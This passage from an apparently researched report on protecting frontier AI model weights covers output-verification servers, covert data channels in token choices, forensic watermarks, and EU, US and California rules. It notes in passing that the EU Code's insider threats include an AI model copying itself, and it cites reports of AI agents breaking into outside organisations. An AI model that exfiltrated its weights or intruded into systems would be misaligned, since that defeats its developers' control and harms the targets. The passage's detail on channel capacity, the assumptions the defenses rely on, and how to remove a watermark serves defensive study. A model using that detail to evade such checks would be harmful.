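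In this design, the server that passes answers to customers records each question, answer and seed, and the model version. A separate verification server picks some of these records at random and reruns them on a trusted copy of the model. If the new answers differ too much from the recorded ones, the security team investigates.

The check takes less computing time than producing the answer. A model has to write one token at a time, but it can process a finished answer in a single pass, which uses the hardware about three to five times as efficiently for short texts. The owner also needs to check only a sample. If 1% of messages carry hidden data, a random sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, even if the service sends 500 million messages a day (a terabyte of text at 2 KB per message).

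But honest answers don't match perfectly either. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, and that order changes with the load on the server. Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same question with the same seed 1,000 times. The next token varied between runs at about 5% of the points in the answers, compared with only 0.2% for Llama-3.1-8B on a machine they controlled.

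The check therefore scores how plausible each token is, given the seed and a realistic amount of rounding error. This also limits how much information an attacker can send. Where the check would accept only one token, the attacker can't convey anything, and where it would accept two, they can convey at most one bit. Without a check, they could choose any token in the model's vocabulary and convey about 16 bits per token.

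Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker who wanted to stay undetected could use less than 0.5% of the possible capacity, so the theft would take at least 200 times as long.

They give the false-alarm rate as below 1% in their summary but as 0.01% in their list of contributions. In 500-token answers, the first rate could wrongly flag up to five tokens per answer, and the second would wrongly flag one token in every 20 answers. Either way, an owner would have to combine the scores of many tokens before acting, but the higher rate would require far more evidence to tell an attack from noise.

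The 200-fold slowdown is relative to an attacker who can use the entire capacity of the text, whereas Brown and colleagues' attacker uses only a tenth. Combining the two papers gives a rough estimate in which s in the formula would fall from 0.1 to 0.005. The 188 days would become 3,750, a little over ten years, and the chance of success would fall from 83% to 2.3%. The estimate is rough because the papers measure capacity differently, and it applies only to text because Rinberg and colleagues did not test images or sound.

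The limit can be even lower if the person receiving the stolen data does not know the seed and the attacker can't predict the random choices. In the experiments, rounding left a choice of token at only about 2% of positions. If each of these positions offers two tokens, the attacker can send at most about 0.02 bits per token, so a terabyte would take 400 trillion tokens. Rinberg and colleagues call this a simplification, since an attacker might find questions that leave the model more choices.

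The method depends on several assumptions:

- The verification server runs the right software, and the attacker does not control it.
- The log contains every message exactly as it left, and nobody can alter it.
- The attacker can't predict which messages the owner will check.
- The attacker can't choose or influence the seeds.
- No data leaves by another route, such as the timing of answers or a physical theft.

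An intruder who has taken over the inference servers may well be able to reach the verification server too. Rinberg and colleagues suggest isolating it, having separate teams run several verification servers, or using software from before the break-in. The verification server also needs its own copy of the weights, which adds another copy to protect. That copy is easier to guard than the others because its server only has to send out a verdict on each message.

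The assumption about the log is a problem when another company hosts the model. On Bedrock, where Anthropic can't see customers' questions or the model's answers, AWS would have to run the verification itself. That would help against an outside intruder but not against theft by the host, the case Habryka described.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported a prototype that runs on real traffic from its own service and checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. It has also started signing all the tokens that pass between its internal systems so that it can detect changes along the way. At the time of the report, the signatures had caught one rare, harmless fault. Anthropic has not published the prototype's false-alarm rate or how much data a thief could still send past it.

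### Watermarks that name the site

Brown and colleagues tested a forensic watermark meant to show which site leaked weights came from. It holds 128 bits, enough to record the time and the data centre or server. They spread the mark over many randomly chosen weights in one layer, changing each very slightly, and added extra bits so that they could still read the mark if some were damaged. They also adjusted the changes to interfere as little as possible with further training.

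Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, so the owner could mark each site's copy separately. An owner that already encrypts each site's file with a different key has to prepare separate files anyway. If every layer carried a mark, the owner could trace a model assembled from parts taken at ten sites back to all ten.

Brown and colleagues could still read the mark without errors after fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens. They consider it the most promising of their defences because it needs few resources and is fairly robust. But the thief in their scenario alters the weights much more, compressing them to about one bit each and then retraining the model on 50 million to a billion tokens. They report no test of whether the mark survives this, and such coarse compression could erase the very small changes that make up the mark.

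The owner also needs the stolen weights to read the mark, so it doesn't help if the thief keeps them private. The mark identifies only a site and a time, so someone still has to search that site's access logs to find the person responsible.

Brown and colleagues did not test the mark against a thief who tries to remove it. Giving each site its own mark may make removal easier, because a thief with copies of the same layer from two sites can compare them and see which weights differ.

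## Rules on where weights may be kept

Developers choose most of their own egress limits, logs and encryption, but governments have begun to set rules. The European Union asks developers to protect their weights wherever they keep them. In January 2025 the United States issued a rule on which countries and companies could receive the weights of the most advanced models, but withdrew it four months later, before anyone had to comply. California makes developers publish how they protect their weights, but none of these three rules limits the number of copies.

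### What the EU Code asks for

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to secure the models and their physical infrastructure. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company can do this. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

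A company that signs the Code must set a "Security Goal", which names the attackers its protection should stop. The goal must cover insiders, outside groups that are not states, and any other attackers the company expects. By Samwald and colleagues' definition, such an outside group is roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals, spends several months and up to €1 million on one operation, and has extensive tools for cyberattacks, but starts with no access to the target. This closely resembles the third of RAND's five classes of attacker. A frontier developer can hardly deny that it expects state spies, but the Code lets it decide how capable a spy agency it must stop.

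That budget buys more than it did in 2025. At GPT-6.2 Astra's $168 a run, $1 million would pay for almost 6,000 attempts.

The Code defines insider threats by access to sensitive resources, not by employer. Its examples include senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and an AI model that copies itself. A host's technician who can reach the servers seems to fit the definition, though the examples don't explicitly include another company's staff. In the argument over Anthropic's policy, this definition would have favoured Karnofsky's broad meaning of "insider", but it would not have helped Anthropic much, because a signatory can't leave insiders out of its security goal.

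A secure internal register of all devices and locations where the company stores weights is the measure that deals most directly with many copies, and its stated aim is accountability for every stored copy. A developer with its own data centres could build the register from its existing inventory, but one that uses outside hosts needs them to report each server they add and each disk they retire. On Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic would have to rely on Amazon's list. A copy that exists only in an accelerator's memory might not count as stored, although a thief could still take it.

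The Code lists further measures, most of which have to work at every site.

| Aim | Listed measure |
|---|---|
| Keep weights off unmanaged devices | Access controls wherever weights are stored, with an alert if someone copies them to an unmanaged device |
| Protect weights in storage and transit | Encryption with at least 256-bit security, and keys in a Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip inside a computer |
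| Protect temporary copies | Decryption only for legitimate use, into memory that empties when the power goes off |
| Protect weights in use | Attested trusted execution environments, "as appropriate" |
| Keep intruders out of buildings | Entry for required staff only, and regular inspections for unauthorised people or devices |
| Control access through software | Approval for each person and program, checked at least every six months, and limits on output |
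| Reduce the risk from insiders | Background checks on employees and contractors who might get access, and few people with direct access |

A company can replace any of these with another measure that achieves the same aim. The words "as appropriate" also allow it to omit trusted execution environments. The inspections could catch someone fitting an interposer, but only if the inspectors open the machines. At a rented site, the inspectors would probably work for the host.

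The Code also calls for frequent red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and for outside security reviews where appropriate. The testers could, for example, try to copy a dummy file out of a host's site.

### Which copies the Code covers

A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This is sensible, since such a model is hardly worth stealing. It also means that the commitment covers fewer of a developer's existing models as open models improve. For example, a company might keep a two-year-old model at fifty sites and its newest at five, and the Code's security measures might apply only to those five. The exemption includes no method for comparing a closed model that is better at biology with an open one that is better at programming.

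The detailed measures protect "unreleased" parameters, but the Code's glossary does not define "unreleased". It could mean weights that the public can't download, which would include the copies that serve Claude or ChatGPT to customers, or only the weights of models that are not yet on sale, which would exclude nearly all the copies in cloud regions. The first reading fits the text better, because signatories have to keep up their security until they publish the weights or securely delete them, and one of the measures protects weights in use.

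### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's AI Office could not enforce them at first. It had to wait one year for new models and must wait two years for existing ones, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC). In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, the Commission told companies that it would focus on whether those that sign the Code follow it. Companies that do not sign have to show that they comply with the Act in some other way.

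The European Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) announces a confidential channel for tips from people who work with model providers, which a technician could use to report an unlisted copy.

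So far the AI Office has mainly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who represents AI companies in their dealings with the office. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said in an interview carried in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the security questions were mainly about how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model. Nobody has reported a fine for poor protection of weights.

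*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their AI agents broke into outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. Lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to testing because it exempts research. If they are right, a company's best model might also fall outside the Act until it goes on sale, even though the Code asks signatories to protect weights throughout development.

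Signatories to the Code must report a theft of weights within five days of learning of it. The Code's definition of theft includes unauthorised access as well as copying, so a company must report a break-in that reached the weights even if it has no proof that they were copied. The report goes to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities, but the reporting rule doesn't require the developer to warn its other hosts.

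### Category 4E091

US export law treats sending certain technology abroad much like shipping goods. On 13 January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would apply this law to the weights of closed AI models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, under a new category numbered 4E091 (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*, 2025). That is about a month's work for 100,000 accelerators that each perform 400 trillion operations a second. The category did not cover published weights.

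According to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025), a developer would have needed a licence or an exception to put a covered model in a data centre in any foreign country. Customers abroad could still have sent questions to a model in the United States, because its weights would not have left the country.

The main exception covered companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries, including Japan, Germany and the UK. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* that for chips, the recipient had to be both headquartered and located in one of these countries. For weights, the exception depended on where the company or its ultimate parent was headquartered. Subject to other restrictions, a US cloud company could therefore have held weights in a country outside the allied group, but a local company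 there could not have received them under this exception.

US export law also treats encrypted files differently from readable ones. Storing unclassified technology abroad does not count as an export if it stays end-to-end encrypted to an approved standard, no third party can decrypt it, and the owner doesn't deliberately store it in China, Russia or certain other countries. A company could therefore probably have kept an encrypted backup of its weights in most countries without a licence, but would probably have needed one to decrypt the weights there and serve customers. The law thus applied its control when the key was released, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic did in their technical design.

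The rule also expanded a programme for approving data centre operators in advance. Approved operators had to meet standards for cybersecurity, buildings and staff, including FedRAMP High, the controls US agencies require for their most sensitive unclassified cloud data. A US operator with the broadest approval had to keep at least half its AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any single country outside the allied group.

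These limits applied to computing power, and capping computing power is a poor way to limit copies of the weights. An operator with a million accelerators could have put 70,000 of them in one such country. If each copy needs 22 accelerators, as in RAND's example of a 1,000 GB model, those 70,000 could hold more than 3,000 copies.

Companies never had to comply with the rule. Compliance was due to begin on 15 May 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), and BIS's *Advanced Compute Resources* (2025) allowed a full year for three paragraphs of the detailed conditions. On 13 May, BIS, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it.

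No other US rule written specifically for weights appears to have replaced it. A developer can generally keep weights in a foreign data centre without a licence, as long as it avoids embargoed countries, companies on US blacklists, and prohibited uses such as weapons of mass destruction. The government now influences foreign sites mainly through export licences for chips. Exporting the most advanced accelerators to many countries still requires a licence, and BIS can attach security conditions to each licence. Those conditions may also protect the weights, but they are often confidential and vary by project.

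### The campus in Abu Dhabi

Nine days after the withdrawal, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced Stargate UAE, a planned 1-gigawatt data centre within a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Stargate UAE* that it expected the first 200 megawatts to start in 2026 and that it had coordinated the agreement closely with the US government.

Several companies share control of Stargate UAE. G42 builds the site, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, and Cisco provides network security, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025) on the UAE president's website, mohamedbinzayed.ae. G42 also pays for the site, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and G42 will build massive AI data center in Abu Dhabi*. The partners do not appear to have published who employs the guards or who may enter the server rooms.

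OODA Loop's *OpenAI Commits to Giant U.A.E. Data Center in Global Expansion* identifies G42's controller as Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother and the country's national security adviser. The site's owner therefore has much closer ties to the state's security services than an ordinary cloud company would. US operators can deny G42's staff access to the software, but they may not be able to prevent the state from entering the building.

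The partners have not publicly settled whether OpenAI may store its weights at the site. If the site answers ChatGPT users' questions, its accelerators have to hold readable weights, though these could belong to a less valuable model. OpenAI could also use the site for other work and keep its best models elsewhere. Under the 2025 rule, OpenAI or Oracle might have qualified for the exception as a US company, but G42 would not have, so the government would have had to decide which of them was really receiving the weights.

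In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to G42, on condition that it meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department did not publish the requirements in detail, so it is unclear whether they cover weights as well as chips.

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, dismissed fears that Gulf countries would pass chips on to China, arguing that server racks weigh about two tonnes and an inspector can count them. Counting racks is a reasonable check on chips, but it wouldn't reveal the theft of weights, because every rack would still be there after a thief had copied the model. The Emirates have a strong reason not to steal, since the United States could stop selling them chips. As with the hosts in Habryka's argument, the strength of that threat depends on the chance of detecting the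 theft.

### California's disclosure law

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and update it at least once a year. The framework must describe, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Developers choose the protections themselves and can describe them without disclosing how many sites hold the weights or who hosts them.

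The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, counts as such an incident if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service quietly copied a frontier model and used it for research, the developer would not have to report the theft under that provision. The state might learn of it only after someone had used the model to hurt people, when it would be too late to do much about the copy.

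| Rule | Counts copies? | Limits copies? | Sets a standard for each site? | Requires disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Yes, in an internal register | No | Yes, with room for alternatives | To the AI Office, plus public summaries where necessary |
| US rule of January 2025 (never enforced) | No | By recipient and country, not by number | For approved data centres | To the government, in applications |
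| US export rules now | No | Only for barred recipients, places and uses | Sometimes, through chip licences | No general duty for weights |
| SB 53 | No | No | No | Yes, to the public |

The EU's register is the only one of these measures that would make a developer find out how many copies of the weights it has. The AI Office can ask to see the register, but the public can't, and the register doesn't limit how many sites a developer may keep copies at.

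### The dispute over location rules

Supporters of location rules argue that some risks depend on the country, however good a data centre's security is, because a government has power over the buildings and staff on its territory. The Biden administration defended its rule on national security grounds. Anthropic supported the rule in April 2025 and asked the government to strengthen it, although Anthropic's argument was mainly about chips.

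Nvidia and Oracle, which both had sales at stake, opposed the rule before it was published and warned that it would hand foreign markets to Chinese competitors. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted the security standards but objected to limits on friendly countries such as Poland and Switzerland, which he thought would look to China instead. When the Trump administration withdrew the rule, it said that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries.

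These objections are stronger for chips than for weights. A country that can't buy accelerators can't build an AI industry, but one without a local copy of a model can usually still use it over the network. Serving users in Abu Dhabi from Frankfurt, about 5,000 kilometres away, adds roughly 50 milliseconds to each exchange, which few of them would notice. A location rule for weights would mainly hurt customers under data-residency rules. If US developers couldn't serve them locally, these customers could download a Chinese model such as Kimi K3 and run it themselves.

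A narrower rule, modelled on the EU's exemption, could avoid part of this conflict. Developers could install a closed model anywhere once a downloadable model had matched it, and the location limits would apply only to the few models above that threshold. Local customers would get models some months behind the best. The threshold would change with every major open release, and a government agency would have to decide each time which closed models had fallen below it.
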